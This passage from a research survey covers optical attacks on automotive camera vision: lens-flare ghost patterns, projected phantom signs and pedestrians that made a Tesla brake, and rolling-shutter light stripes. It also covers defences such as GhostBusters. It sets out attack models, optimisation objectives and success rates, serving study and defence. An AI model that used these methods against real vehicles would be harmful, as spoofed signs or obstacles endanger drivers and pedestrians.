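where $I$ is the light from the projector at the camera and $I_{\text{env}}$ is the ambient light, both in lux. With 400 lux from the projector and 300 lux of ambient light, the paper keeps only three sevenths, or 43%, of its recorded brightness.

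The complete channel model predicts the recorded colour $y$ of a point from the colour $\delta$ sent to the projector and the colour $x$ that the object would otherwise have:

$$y = \gamma(I)\left(\rho\, I\, H\, \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|} + x\right)$$

A separate fitted curve gives $I$, which rises with the lamp's power and with the largest of the three colour values in $\delta$, levels off near the projector's maximum, and falls with the square of the distance. The constant $\rho$ converts this light into the brightness of the ghost. The matrix $H$ corrects for colour distortion by the projector and camera. Man and colleagues estimated $H$ by projecting 100 random colours against a dark background and choosing the matrix with the smallest squared error. The estimated matrix preserved more blue than red or green, which is why their finished patterns look blue.

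The factor $\gamma$ multiplies both the ghost and the object, so exposure control changes their absolute levels but not the ratio between them. As the projector gets brighter, the object's term falls towards zero, while the ghost's brightness rises towards a ceiling set by $\rho I_{\text{env}}$. Without this adjustment, the added light would push the pixels towards white. A projector can only add light, as with the stop-sign patterns of Lovisotto and colleagues, but here the camera's exposure control also darkens the whole picture equally.

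### From the channel model to a pattern

Man and colleagues consider two attackers, both of whom can experiment on a camera of the same type as the victim's. The first does not know the classifier. This attacker takes a picture of the desired sign, shrinks it until it fits the ghost, and projects it. The second is a white-box attacker with respect to the classifier and computes a pattern by solving

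$$\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\Delta)\big] + c \cdot \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{i \neq t} \mathbb{E}[Z_i(y)] - \mathbb{E}[Z_t(y)]\Big\}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the projected grid and $\mu$ holds the average red, green and blue values of its cells. The actual values vary randomly around these averages because the channel is noisy. $Z_i(y)$ is the classifier's score for label $i$ before scores are converted to probabilities, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The second term falls as the score of $t$ rises relative to the highest score among the other labels, until $t$ exceeds that score by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this term relative to the penalty $R$.

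At each step, the optimiser uses the channel model to predict $y$, the image the camera would record with the current pattern over the object, and scores it. It averages over simulated noise, much as expectation over transformation averages over viewpoints, but keeps the viewpoint fixed.

The penalty $R$ increases with the amount of light, and increases much faster for negative values, which a projector cannot produce. Coarse grids also give the optimiser few colour values to adjust. A 2 by 2 grid has 12, compared with 3,072 for a 32 by 32 grid.

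### Creating and altering signs in the laboratory

The main classifier distinguished eight kinds of traffic sign and was correct on 96% of its test images. Man and colleagues tested two kinds of targeted attack on it. For creating attacks, they placed a blackboard behind the ghost, and for altering attacks, they placed a printed sign behind it. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier gave the cropped picture the attacker's chosen label. These rates are for an attacker who only shrinks a picture of a sign.

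| Distance | Creating, image files | Creating, through the camera | Altering, image files | Altering, through the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 m | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 m | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 m | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 5 m | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

Even at one metre, success rates with the camera and projector were less than half those with image files. At four and five metres, the creating attack's success rates were close to the 12.5% expected by chance. A classifier that returned the same label for every picture would reach that rate if each of the eight signs were the target equally often.

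Optimised patterns did much better. In simulation with the channel model, creating attacks always succeeded at all five grid sizes. Through the real camera, they succeeded every time at one metre and slightly less often farther away. Altering attacks were weaker, especially from three metres, because the real sign remained visible through the ghost and the two did not line up perfectly. With an 8 by 8 grid, simulated altering attacks succeeded 75% of the time on average, but for nearly every pair of signs the attack either always worked or never did. The school sign was the hardest label to produce, which Man and colleagues attribute to its unusual colour and shape.

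They also tested two classifiers of everyday objects, in simulation only. Attacks on a ten-label classifier trained on CIFAR-10 images succeeded more often than those on the traffic-sign model. Against Inception v3, which has 1,000 labels, targeted attacks nearly always succeeded with grids of 15 by 15 cells or more, but their success rate fell sharply at 10 by 10 and below. Untargeted altering attacks succeeded in 50% of cases with a single cell, 80% with a 2 by 2 grid, and 100% from 3 by 3 upwards. An attacker who will accept any error can therefore use a much coarser ghost image, and so attack from farther away.

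### Other cameras and the street

The creating attack was less successful on a second driving camera, which had a simpler lens and a smaller aperture. It succeeded 75% of the time at one metre, 46.25% at two, 33.75% at three and 12.5% at four, where 12.5% is the rate expected by chance. Man and colleagues had not refitted the channel model and could not switch on this camera's automatic exposure. They suggest that the missing exposure control contributed to the decline, but the test cannot show how much because the lens, grid size and model fit also differed.

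An indoor security camera recorded six pictures on a monitor, including people's sunglasses and a sweatshirt, while the projector cast ten different 3 by 3 patterns per picture into the camera's lens. The attacks were untargeted. Inception v3 had labelled the original files correctly but gave a wrong label for every recording, such as "geyser" or "jellyfish". It was not tested on the same monitor pictures filmed with the projector off, which would have given the baseline error rate.

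For the outdoor test, Man and colleagues put a camera on the bonnet of a car at an intersection with a stop sign. The projector stood on the kerb about four metres from the camera. Altering attacks failed completely at noon, in 40,000 lux. They succeeded in 51% of cases at dusk, in 4,000 lux, and in 42.9% at night, in 30 lux with the headlights on. These rates were about 30% lower than in the laboratory at the same distance, partly because the channel model was derived indoors.

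At dusk and at night, every attempt to make the classifier label the stop sign as a yield, added-lane or pedestrian-crossing sign succeeded. The average success rate at night was 42.9%, or three sevenths, which would follow if attempts at the other four labels always failed. An attacker who only wants the car to miss the stop sign could choose one of the three labels that always worked, so the average understates the danger in these conditions.

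It is unclear how the attack succeeded at dusk, when the ambient light was about 4,000 lux, ten times the limit Lovisotto and colleagues gave for projection onto a sign. Man and colleagues estimate that the attack works reliably when the projector delivers four thirds of the ambient light to the camera, or about 53,000 lux at noon. Their laboratory projector delivered at most 1,200 lux at one metre. With the same output outdoors, only about 75 lux would have reached the camera from four metres, less than 2% of the ambient light at dusk. Their exposure formula predicts almost no darkening at that ratio. The outdoor output may have been higher, or the meter may have recorded light from the sky that never entered the lens.

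### Coated lenses and false distances

Anti-reflection coatings weaken the reflections the attack depends on, though Man and colleagues say they know of no lens entirely free of flare, even with a coating. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) found GhostImage harder to carry out on cameras with commonly used coatings, but they give no success rate. Their coated lenses still produced a green ghost under strong white light. A ghost limited to green would give the optimiser much less control over colour than a full-colour pattern.

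Zhou and colleagues found another use for such ghosts, which doesn't require a pattern. Their target was a stereo camera, which estimates distance from the shift of an object between the left and right pictures, rather than a classifier or an object detector. They aimed one light at each lens. When the depth software mistook the two green ghosts for a single object, it calculated a false distance

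$$z_{\text{false}} = \frac{b}{s - b}\, z$$

where $z$ is the true distance of the lights, $s$ is the spacing between them and $b$ is the spacing between the lenses. With lights one metre apart, lenses 12 centimetres apart and a true distance of four metres, the false obstacle appears at about 55 centimetres. Combined with a second method that uses the glare of the lights themselves, the attack produced false distances on a commercial drone from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. It made the flying drone brake and drift.

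In these tests, the benefit of automatic exposure seemed to depend on the camera. On the drone, the ghost attack usually failed by day, and Zhou and colleagues think the bright beams caused the camera to reduce its exposure until the ghosts were hard to see. That agrees with the channel model in GhostImage, where $\gamma$ dims the ghost as well as the scene. On another stereo camera, however, ghosts still produced false depth by day at 9 to 11 metres, where glare no longer did.

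Later attacks depend less on projecting a picture. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Zhang and colleagues that chooses a ready-made image of lens flare and optimises its position so that a classifier misreads a traffic sign. He, Zhuang and colleagues scratched the lens or its cover so that headlights and reflections leave streaks near a vehicle. In tests on recorded driving scenes, models that estimate distance from a single picture placed vehicles up to 32% too close or up to 36% too far away. The attack requires brief physical access to the camera, but afterwards it needs no projector and the attacker does not have to be present.

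No independent replication of GhostImage's classification results appears to have been published. Zhou and colleagues confirm that flare from a remote light can mislead a vision system, but not that a projected pattern can control a classifier's label at the rates GhostImage reported.

### Preventing and detecting ghosts

A lens hood blocks light from outside the field of view, but it narrows that field and cannot stop ghosts from a lamp within it. Zhou and colleagues tried polarising film, which reduced ordinary glare but not lens flare or light aimed straight at the camera. Man and colleagues mention liquid lenses, which focus by changing shape and have fewer reflection paths, and also maps of known signs and additional sensors. A map of signs would not help against a false pedestrian, and additional sensors mainly make the attack harder.

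Software that removes flare is a possible defense, and it could also prevent the errors that flare causes without an attacker. In some pictures in *FlareX* (2025), flare hid bicycles and motorcycles from an object detector, which found them after software removed the flare. *PaniCar* (2025) tested four removal methods on flare from emergency-vehicle lights and found them neither accurate nor fast enough for driving.

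Harmless ghosts are common, which makes attacks hard to detect. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2023), an extended version of the GhostImage paper, narrows the task to checking whether a ghost overlaps a detected object, then uses consistency over space and time to discard false alarms. The worst equal error rate on its experimental data was 5%, meaning that at one setting the detector missed 5% of attacks and raised an alarm on 5% of harmless cases. An adaptive attacker might do better, and the original GhostImage paper had warned that attackers could design ghosts to deceive a detector.

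A more general method ignores the pixels and compares an object's label with its movement. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, a model for sequences, to predict an object's class from the position and size of its box over successive frames. Their program, PercepGuard, raises an alarm if that class differs from the detector's label. For example, a car relabelled as a person still has a wide box and moves at the speed of a car.

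PercepGuard detected up to 99% of simulated patch attacks, with false alarms on at most 5% of unaltered tracks. An adaptive attacker who also distorted the bounding boxes reduced detection to 85.6%. When PercepGuard also used the speed of the camera's own car and its speed relative to the object, detection rose to 99% in simulated driving. In physical tests with patterns shown on a screen or projected, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

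Man and colleagues list ghost images among the attacks that PercepGuard should cover, but their physical tests displayed the patterns on vehicles instead of projecting them into the lens. The stop-sign attack also shows a limitation of PercepGuard. Stop signs and yield signs both stand still on posts beside the road, so their bounding boxes move through the image in much the same way, and there is little inconsistency to detect when one label changes to the other.

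## Projected pictures that driver-assistance systems take for real objects

Commercial driver-assistance systems have reacted to ordinary pictures of road signs and pedestrians projected onto a surface or shown on a screen, so an attacker does not always need a ghost in the lens or, as in *SLAP*, a pattern computed for a particular model. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, call such a picture a phantom, meaning a visual object with no depth that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) accepts as real. Using a phantom is a creating attack, because it makes the system detect an object that is not there.

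The phantom experiments were mainly system tests, which observe what a whole product does, whereas most of the experiments described so far were component tests, which score a model on images. The researchers treated each product as a black box, so their results show how it reacted but not which model inside it made the error.

### Why a camera accepts a flat picture

An object detector learns from labelled photographs to recognise combinations of edges, outlines and colours. A sharp picture of a stop sign contains nearly the same combinations as the sign itself, so it gets a similar score. Nassi and colleagues blame the training, which never required the models to distinguish real objects from fake ones. The same error can occur without an attacker, and *bAdvertisement* (2022) includes a picture of a Tesla system that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

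A single frame also reveals little about an object's real size. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers a width

$$w = \frac{\ell\, W}{Z}$$

on the sensor, where $\ell$ is the focal length of the lens. A 60-centimetre sign ten metres away and a 30-centimetre picture five metres away therefore look equally large.

To reject the projected picture, the software needs a further test, such as comparing successive frames. As the car approaches, a picture lying flat on the road changes shape in the image, while a standing person mainly gets larger. This helps less with traffic signs, which are flat themselves, so the software would have to judge whether a sign's location is plausible, for example whether there is a post underneath.

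Other sensors can measure depth directly, but the Tesla Model X in these experiments had radar and ultrasonic sensors and still reacted to phantoms. Nassi and colleagues think its software probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy. Such a policy can be reasonable. If $p$ is the probability that an obstacle is real, braking has the lower expected cost when

$$p\, C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\, C_{\text{false}}$$

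where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of ignoring a real obstacle and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of braking for nothing. If the first cost is 99 times the second, the car should brake whenever $p$ exceeds 1%. A radar that detects nothing lowers $p$, but perhaps not below that threshold. These numbers are only an illustration, and the researchers inferred the policy from the car's behaviour.

### A false speed limit projected from a drone

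The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on device with a camera on the windscreen and a small display that alerts the driver. It recognises speed-limit signs but does not control the car. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021) tested how closely a projected sign has to resemble a real one before the device reports it. An earlier preprint on this work, *MobilBye*, appeared in 2019.

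In preliminary tests, Nassi and colleagues projected signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 kilometres an hour. The device detected signs from roughly 5 to 16 metres away, depending on their size, and never detected one smaller than 16 centimetres across. It still detected signs when their colours were changed, even a black-and-white speed-limit sign, but it rejected all seven altered outlines, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star. They conclude that the device uses only shape, but a camera or a model that discards most colour information would produce the same result.

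They also projected 21 speed limits that are not used on real roads. The device ignored 15 of them, including 27, 43 and 200. It correctly displayed the limit of 5, but it reported 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The paper concludes that the system does not ignore incorrect limits, but this is true of only six of the 21. The five misread limits suggest that the recogniser sometimes assigns an unfamiliar sign to one of its existing classes.

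The researchers made 20 drives in every hour of the day to measure the effect of ambient light. The attack was possible at all hours but worked best in the evening and at night. A projection lasting 100 milliseconds was enough, while shorter ones failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate. At the test speed, the car travels about 70 centimetres in 100 milliseconds.

In the final demonstration, a drone carrying a portable projector cast a speed-limit sign onto a building beside a city street. As the car passed, the device displayed a limit of 90 kilometres an hour on a road where the limit was 30. The paper describes this as a successful attack but gives no number of attempts. The demonstration shows only a false notification, because the driver still controlled the car's speed.

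### Phantoms that made a Tesla brake

When engaged, Autopilot controls a Tesla's speed, so a phantom can change how the car drives. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested the Model X with two generations of Tesla's driver-assistance hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3.

On a closed road, researchers projected a pedestrian in front of an HW 2.5 Tesla travelling at 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed a person, and the car braked to 14 mph. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a 2020 Wired article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, says the car stopped for the pedestrian, but the researchers themselves report only that it slowed to 14 mph.

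They then measured how long a stop sign had to be visible for the Tesla to detect it. They projected 24-frame-per-second videos onto a screen two metres in front of the car. The first video showed the sign for one frame in each second, the next for two consecutive frames, and so on up to 24. Within each video, the sign started one frame later each second, so that the result would not depend on when it appeared. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or about ten frames.

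A video with a ten-frame sign contains only 15 possible starting positions. If the researchers played each video once, the perfect score at that duration comes from 15 appearances, which is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 82%. The perfect scores at every longer duration make a rate that low less likely. But a sign on a screen two metres away is much easier to detect than one beside a road.

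The billboard experiment in *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) used the HW 3 car. The researchers embedded a stop sign in a fast-food advertisement for 500 milliseconds and played it on a television in the middle of a campus road. Autopilot stopped the car in the road. The sign appeared in the upper left corner of the screen, and the researchers had written a program to find parts of a video that attract little attention. Half a second is long enough for a person looking at that corner to see the sign, so the attack stays hidden only if people are looking elsewhere.

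| Product | Phantom | Time visible | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Speed-limit sign on a projector screen | 100 ms was enough | False notification |
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Speed-limit sign projected from a drone | Not reported | False notification |
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Road sign in a billboard video | 125 ms was enough | False notification |
| Tesla Model X, HW 2.5 | Pedestrian projected onto a road | Not reported | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
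| Tesla Model X, HW 3 | Stop sign in an advertisement | 500 ms | Stopped in the road |

The project's web page gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla stop. That is probably a mix-up, since the Wired article gives that time, an eighth of a second, for the Mobileye device and 0.42 seconds for the Tesla.

Neither the pedestrian test nor the billboard test has a published success rate, so they show that the car can react to a phantom but not how often it would do so on an ordinary road. The pedestrian projection also needs darkness, for the same reason as the projected patterns on stop signs. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a patent application for a defence against phantoms, puts daytime ambient light at 1,000 to 2,000 lux. That is far below the daylight levels in the stop-sign and ghost-image studies and corresponds to a dull day.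 A billboard is less limited by daylight because it emits its own light and is already bright enough to read.

### GhostBusters

The defence, called GhostBusters, checks each sign that an object detector finds. It uses only the camera and divides the task among four small neural networks, each given a different version of the picture.

The context model gets the area around the sign, with the sign blanked out, and checks whether a sign belongs there. A sign in the middle of the road or in the sky would be suspicious. The surface model gets a close crop of the sign in full colour, which may show bricks or leaves if the sign is projected onto a wall or a bush. Because the paint on a real sign reflects light differently from a projection, the light model gets a map of brightness, in which each pixel's red, green and blue values are replaced with the largest of the three.

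The depth model takes as input an image of optical flow, which is how far and in what direction each part of the camera image has moved since the previous frame. From a moving car, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the flow gives some information about depth without a second camera.

A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It uses the internal activations $h$ of the four models instead of their yes-or-no verdicts, which keeps information about how each model reached its answer. The result is a score

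$$s = g(h_C, h_S, h_L, h_D)$$

for context, surface, light and depth, and the program rejects the sign as a phantom if $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The researchers collected images of real signs by driving through a city at night with a dashboard camera, and images of phantoms by driving past 40 types of projected sign on nine surfaces. The two sets provided 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. The researchers trained the context model on a separate set of 20,658 road scenes. They then raised $\tau$ until the program accepted every real sign in the test set. At this false-positive rate of zero, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms. The patent application also reports results for smaller combinations of models at the same false-positive rate.

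| Models used | Phantoms detected |
|---|---|
| Context only | 4.9% |
| Depth only | 15.0% |
| Surface only | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| One ordinary network, no committee | 90.6% |

Adding a model did not always help. The surface model alone detected 79.6% of phantoms, but the surface and light models together detected none. This can happen under the zero-false-positive rule because if one unusual real sign gets a very high score, $\tau$ has to rise above it, and most phantoms may then score below $\tau$. The comparison depends heavily on a few extreme images, and going from three models to four changed the outcome for only a handful of test pictures. The advantage over a single network is also uncertain, because the researchers elsewhere report 97.6% for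 that network instead of 90.6%.

The researchers chose the threshold to give zero false positives on the same images they used to report the result, so the zero rate does not predict the rate on new roads. If that rate were small but not zero, the number of false alarms would depend on how rare attacks are.

The test set included phantoms on surfaces absent from the training set, but the patent application gives no separate score for them. The overall score of 99.4% therefore does not show how well GhostBusters detects phantoms on new surfaces. The data also come from night driving and contain only signs, so they do not cover projected pedestrians or phantoms in daylight.

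GhostBusters needs about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. When the researchers put it behind seven sign detectors, the attack success rate fell from between 81.2% and 99.7% to below 1% on average. Under eight kinds of white-box attack computed against the models, the committee was more accurate than any single expert by over 50% on average. The researchers explain that an attacker controls the projected colours but not the wall or its position. However, an adaptive attacker could choose the location carefully. A smooth, blank panel on a roadside post could pass the context and surface checks, and a real sign is flat too, so the attacker would mainly have to fool the light model.

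### A vulnerability or a limit of the product

The researchers reported their findings to Mobileye and Tesla between May and October 2019. According to the researchers' account in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", since the device had recognised an image of a street sign, as it should. Tesla declined to comment because some of the research had used an experimental stop-sign recognition system. That objection could apply to the stop-sign tests, but not to the braking for a projected pedestrian.

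Nassi and colleagues write that phantoms are "definitely not bugs" and that no simple patch would remove them. They agree with Mobileye on this point but disagree about what the product should do. The Mobileye device worked correctly if its job is to recognise pictures of signs, but it gave false information if it is meant to tell the driver the speed limit.

In 2020, Tesla wrote to the researchers that Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over. Mirsky replied, in an article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, that people do not keep their full attention on the road while using it. Tesla's argument is weaker for phantoms than for missed obstacles. An attentive driver can brake for a pedestrian the car has missed, but when the car brakes for a phantom, neither its driver nor the driver behind can respond until it has started to slow down.

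Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the self-driving company Cruise, objected that the attack would not work on most truly autonomous cars, which carry lidar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and does not detect the image on a billboard. Nassi replied that a car that disregards any obstacle its other sensors miss will probably have some accidents. The researchers had not tested a car with lidar, so no experiment supports either claim. Miller's argument is strongest for a pedestrian projected onto an empty road, where lidar would detect only the road surface. It is weaker for a stop sign on a billboard, because lidar would detect a solid panel and the software would still have to decide whether the sign applies to the car.

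### Phantoms since 2020

We found no published test of projected or billboard phantoms on a commercial driving system from 2025 or 2026. The results above therefore apply to the Mobileye 630 PRO and to a Model X running software from 2019 and 2020. Later versions may combine cameras and frames differently or include additional checks.

Later research has mostly changed how the attacker presents the picture. *bAdvertisement* hides a traffic sign in a printed advertisement, such as one on the side of a bus, by altering parts of the design so that a driver-assistance system detects the sign but people do not notice it. The attacker makes the change at the printing house and does not have to hack a screen, but the poster, like a sticker, leaves evidence.

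*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic art, which is drawn distorted so that it looks right from one viewpoint. Research object detectors, including YOLOv5, reported vehicles where the road had only a drawing. A map of the image regions that most influenced YOLOv5 highlighted the wheels and rear edges of the drawn vehicle, which supports the explanation that detectors match local features. The study attributes the attack's success on several detectors to a feature-extraction procedure that "all current vision-based systems" share. Tests on research detectors cannot establish that this claim holds for commercial cars, which may check a detection against other frames or sensors before braking.

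Models that estimate three-dimensional positions from camera images are vulnerable too. In 2025, Wang and colleagues placed an optimised poster on the road, and such a model detected a nonexistent object near it. A depth estimate is not an independent check if the model derives it from the same misleading picture. *Ghost Attack* (2026) applies the idea to face recognition, using an optical illusion in free space that requires neither access to the model nor a pattern computed for the target.

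## Flickering light and the rolling shutter

A rolling shutter exposes the sensor's rows in turn, so rows exposed while a flickering lamp is on come out brighter than rows exposed while it is off. The camera's readout thus turns the flicker into a pattern across the image, without the projector that a phantom or a patterned ghost image needs.

### How a pulse becomes a stripe

Let $\Delta$ be the time between the start of one row and the start of the next, and $t_{\text{exp}}$ the exposure time of each row. Row $i$ collects light from $i\Delta$ to $i\Delta + t_{\text{exp}}$. If a pulse begins at time $s$ and lasts $t_{\text{on}}$, the row catches part of it when

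$$i\Delta < s + t_{\text{on}} \quad \text{and} \quad i\Delta + t_{\text{exp}} > s$$

The starting times that meet both conditions span $t_{\text{on}} + t_{\text{exp}}$, so the number of affected rows is about

$$N \approx \frac{t_{\text{on}} + t_{\text{exp}}}{\Delta}$$

*They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact number of rows, which varies by at most two depending on when the pulse begins.

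A camera that reads 1,080 rows in 20 milliseconds takes 18.5 microseconds per row. If each row is exposed for 0.5 milliseconds, a 1-millisecond pulse from a lamp affects the rows read over 1.5 milliseconds, which is 81 rows or 7.5% of the picture's height. Only the middle 27 rows receive the lamp's light for their whole exposure. In the 27 rows on either side, the added light falls to zero towards the edge of the band.

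In dim light, automatic exposure lengthens $t_{\text{exp}}$. For the same camera and the same pulse, the stripe then changes as follows.

| Exposure | Rows affected | Rows in each fading edge | Share of the exposure with the lamp on, in the brightest rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 81 | 27 | 100% |
| 1 ms | 108 | 54 | 100% |
| 2 ms | 162 | 54 | 50% |
| 10 ms | 594 | 54 | 10% |

As the exposure gets longer, the edges of the stripe soften first. Once the exposure is longer than the pulse, the stripe spreads over more of the picture and stands out less from the ambient light. If the lamp pulses repeatedly, the stripes can disappear. For example, if the lamp flashes every 2 milliseconds and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, every row collects the light of exactly five pulses.

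Köhler and colleagues put outdoor light at more than 30,000 lux at midday and about 400 lux at sunset. A camera that adjusted only its exposure time would need about 7.5 milliseconds at sunset to match a 0.1-millisecond exposure at midday.

The stripes stay in place only if the lamp's flash rate is a whole multiple of the frame rate. If the example camera takes 30 frames a second and the lamp flashes 30.1 times, each flash arrives 0.11 milliseconds earlier in its frame than the one before. The stripe moves up about six rows per frame and takes six seconds to cross the picture. Köhler and colleagues write that stripes scroll downwards when the lamp is faster, but if the camera reads from the top, they should move up. This drift matters because a pattern that fools a model at one height may have no effect at another.

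### Laser light sent into the lens

Köhler and colleagues pointed a pulsed laser at eight cameras while each filmed a printed picture of a busy junction. The seven cameras with rolling shutters, which ranged from cheap home cameras to a smartphone, all recorded stripes. The eighth, whose global shutter exposes every row at once, recorded none.

In this design the attacker gets no feedback from the camera and doesn't know when a frame begins, so the stripes land at unpredictable heights and the attacker can't aim them at a particular object. The attack tries to hide as many objects as possible from an object detector. It requires no access to the detector, and the attacker can estimate most of the timing from the camera's data sheet. On two cameras, the predicted stripe widths closely matched the filmed ones. The exposure time is harder to estimate, and Köhler and colleagues calculated that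 a poor estimate could make a stripe more than four times as wide as planned.

The paper's main result, that the attack hides up to 75% of objects, comes from simulation. Köhler and colleagues filmed laser stripes in near darkness and laid them over frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, which produced about seven million altered frames. They ran two detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, on the clean and altered versions. An object counted as hidden if the detector drew a box around it in the clean frame but no box in the altered frame matched that one. Objects the detector had already missed in the clean frame therefore did not count as successes. Two boxes matched if their overlap was more than half of their combined area.

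The body of the paper reports higher rates than the abstract. For the same total light per frame, many narrow stripes hid more objects, especially small ones, than one wide stripe. At an exposure of 0.2 milliseconds, the narrow stripes hid 82% of objects from SSD and 51% from Faster R-CNN. The longest pulses raised these rates to as much as 90% and 65%.

These results account for ambient light only through the exposure time. The test camera set its exposure time to 0.032 milliseconds on a sunny day and 0.2 milliseconds on a cloudy one, and the attack hid more objects at the cloudy-day setting. The simulation did not vary the laser's distance or put the camera in a moving car. It also left out any change in exposure or focus that the laser might cause, although Köhler and colleagues say most of their settings did not cause such a change.

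They also added the stripes to the camera feed of a simulated self-driving car. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, the collision rate rose from 5% to 67% with SSD and from 5% to 47% with Faster R-CNN. With a cyclist, it rose from 15% to 65% with SSD and from 0% to 97% with Faster R-CNN. The detector that lost fewer objects in the component test did worse in one of the two driving scenarios. The rates are approximate at best, since the paper describes 50 runs per scenario, and neither 5% nor 15% of 50 is a whole number.

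### LEDs that light the object

An attacker who controls the lighting does not have to hit the lens. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, a paper presented at the CVPR conference in 2021, lit objects with coloured LEDs that seemed to shine steadily. Their target was the image classifier ResNet-101, and their attacker was white-box. The channel model predicts the picture as

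$$I(x,y) = I_{\text{amb}}(x,y) + I_{\text{sig}}(x,y)\, g(y+\delta), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{t_{\text{exp}}}\int_{t_y}^{t_y+t_{\text{exp}}} f(t)\,dt$$

Here $I_{\text{amb}}$ is the picture under ambient light alone, and $I_{\text{sig}}$ is the picture under the attacker's lamp alone at full brightness. The lamp's signal $f(t)$ varies between 0 and 1, and $g(y)$ is its average over row $y$'s exposure, which begins at $t_y$. The offset $\delta$ accounts for not knowing when the camera takes the picture. The optimiser uses expectation over transformation, with random offsets, viewpoints and colour errors.

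Each stripe has a single translucent colour across the whole width of the picture, which limits the labels the attack can produce. Sayles and colleagues therefore ran a short untargeted attack first and chose their target labels from the unrelated ones the classifier began to favour. Even then, success rates in simulation ranged from 99% for getting a coffee mug classified as "perfume" to 10% for getting a football classified as "thimble".

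In physical tests on the mug, the classifier returned "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from varied angles and distances at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72% of 194 photographs at 1/750 of a second. Without the attack, it labelled the mug correctly in all the comparison photographs.

The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. Before classification, the software shrank each photograph to about 250 rows, spaced about 0.12 milliseconds apart in the camera's readout. An exposure of 1/2000 of a second blends the light signal across about four of these rows, while 1/250 blends it across 33.

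Sayles and colleagues could not find one signal that worked across a wide range of ambient light, so they computed separate signals for different light levels. The attack succeeded more often when the LEDs supplied a larger share of the total light. They expected an attacker to work indoors or in low light. They reported no tests on a moving camera.

In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the attacker installs flickering LEDs where a victim registers for face recognition, so that the stored pictures contain similar stripes. Later, the attacker stands under similar light and tries to pass as the victim. With at most three attempts, this worked in up to 88% of cases in simulation and up to 40% with real cameras. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but has to control the lighting both at registration and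 during the attack.

### Keeping the stripes on a sign as a car approaches

A car's software may compare several frames before acting on a sign, and stripes that roll across the sign can produce a different label in each frame. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, a system designed to keep the wrong label stable. LEDs near the sign shine flickering light on it, and a roadside tracker measures the distance to the car.

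The target is an image classifier trained on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, which receives a cut-out from the object detector YOLO. The detector still located the sign accurately under attack. If the sign fills $N_{\text{sign}}$ rows of the picture, the lamp has to play its signal for

$$t_{\text{att}} = N_{\text{sign}}\,\Delta + t_{\text{exp}}$$

in each frame. For the example camera above, a sign that fills 54 rows at 20 metres fills 108 at 10 metres, and the signal has to stretch from 1.5 to 2.5 milliseconds. The sign also moves up or down in the picture, so the start time changes as well.

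GhostStripe has two versions. GhostStripe1 matches the lamp's flicker to the camera's frame rate, which stops the stripes from rolling through the image but leaves their vertical position to chance, so the attack is untargeted. GhostStripe2 also uses the start time of each frame, which makes a targeted attack possible. The timing comes from a sensor that the attacker has to attach to the camera's wiring beforehand, for example with the help of a garage, so the attack is not purely remote.

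Guo and colleagues drove a car towards a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour, in daylight under partly cloudy skies. The classifier had made no errors on clean footage of their test signs. The table gives average shares of frames, and the results for the two full versions of GhostStripe assume a white-box attacker. The last column shows how often the classifier output the attacker's chosen label for GhostStripe2, and the most frequent wrong label for GhostStripe1 and the untargeted baselines.

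| Light signal | Any wrong label | Most frequent or chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Method of Sayles and colleagues, without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

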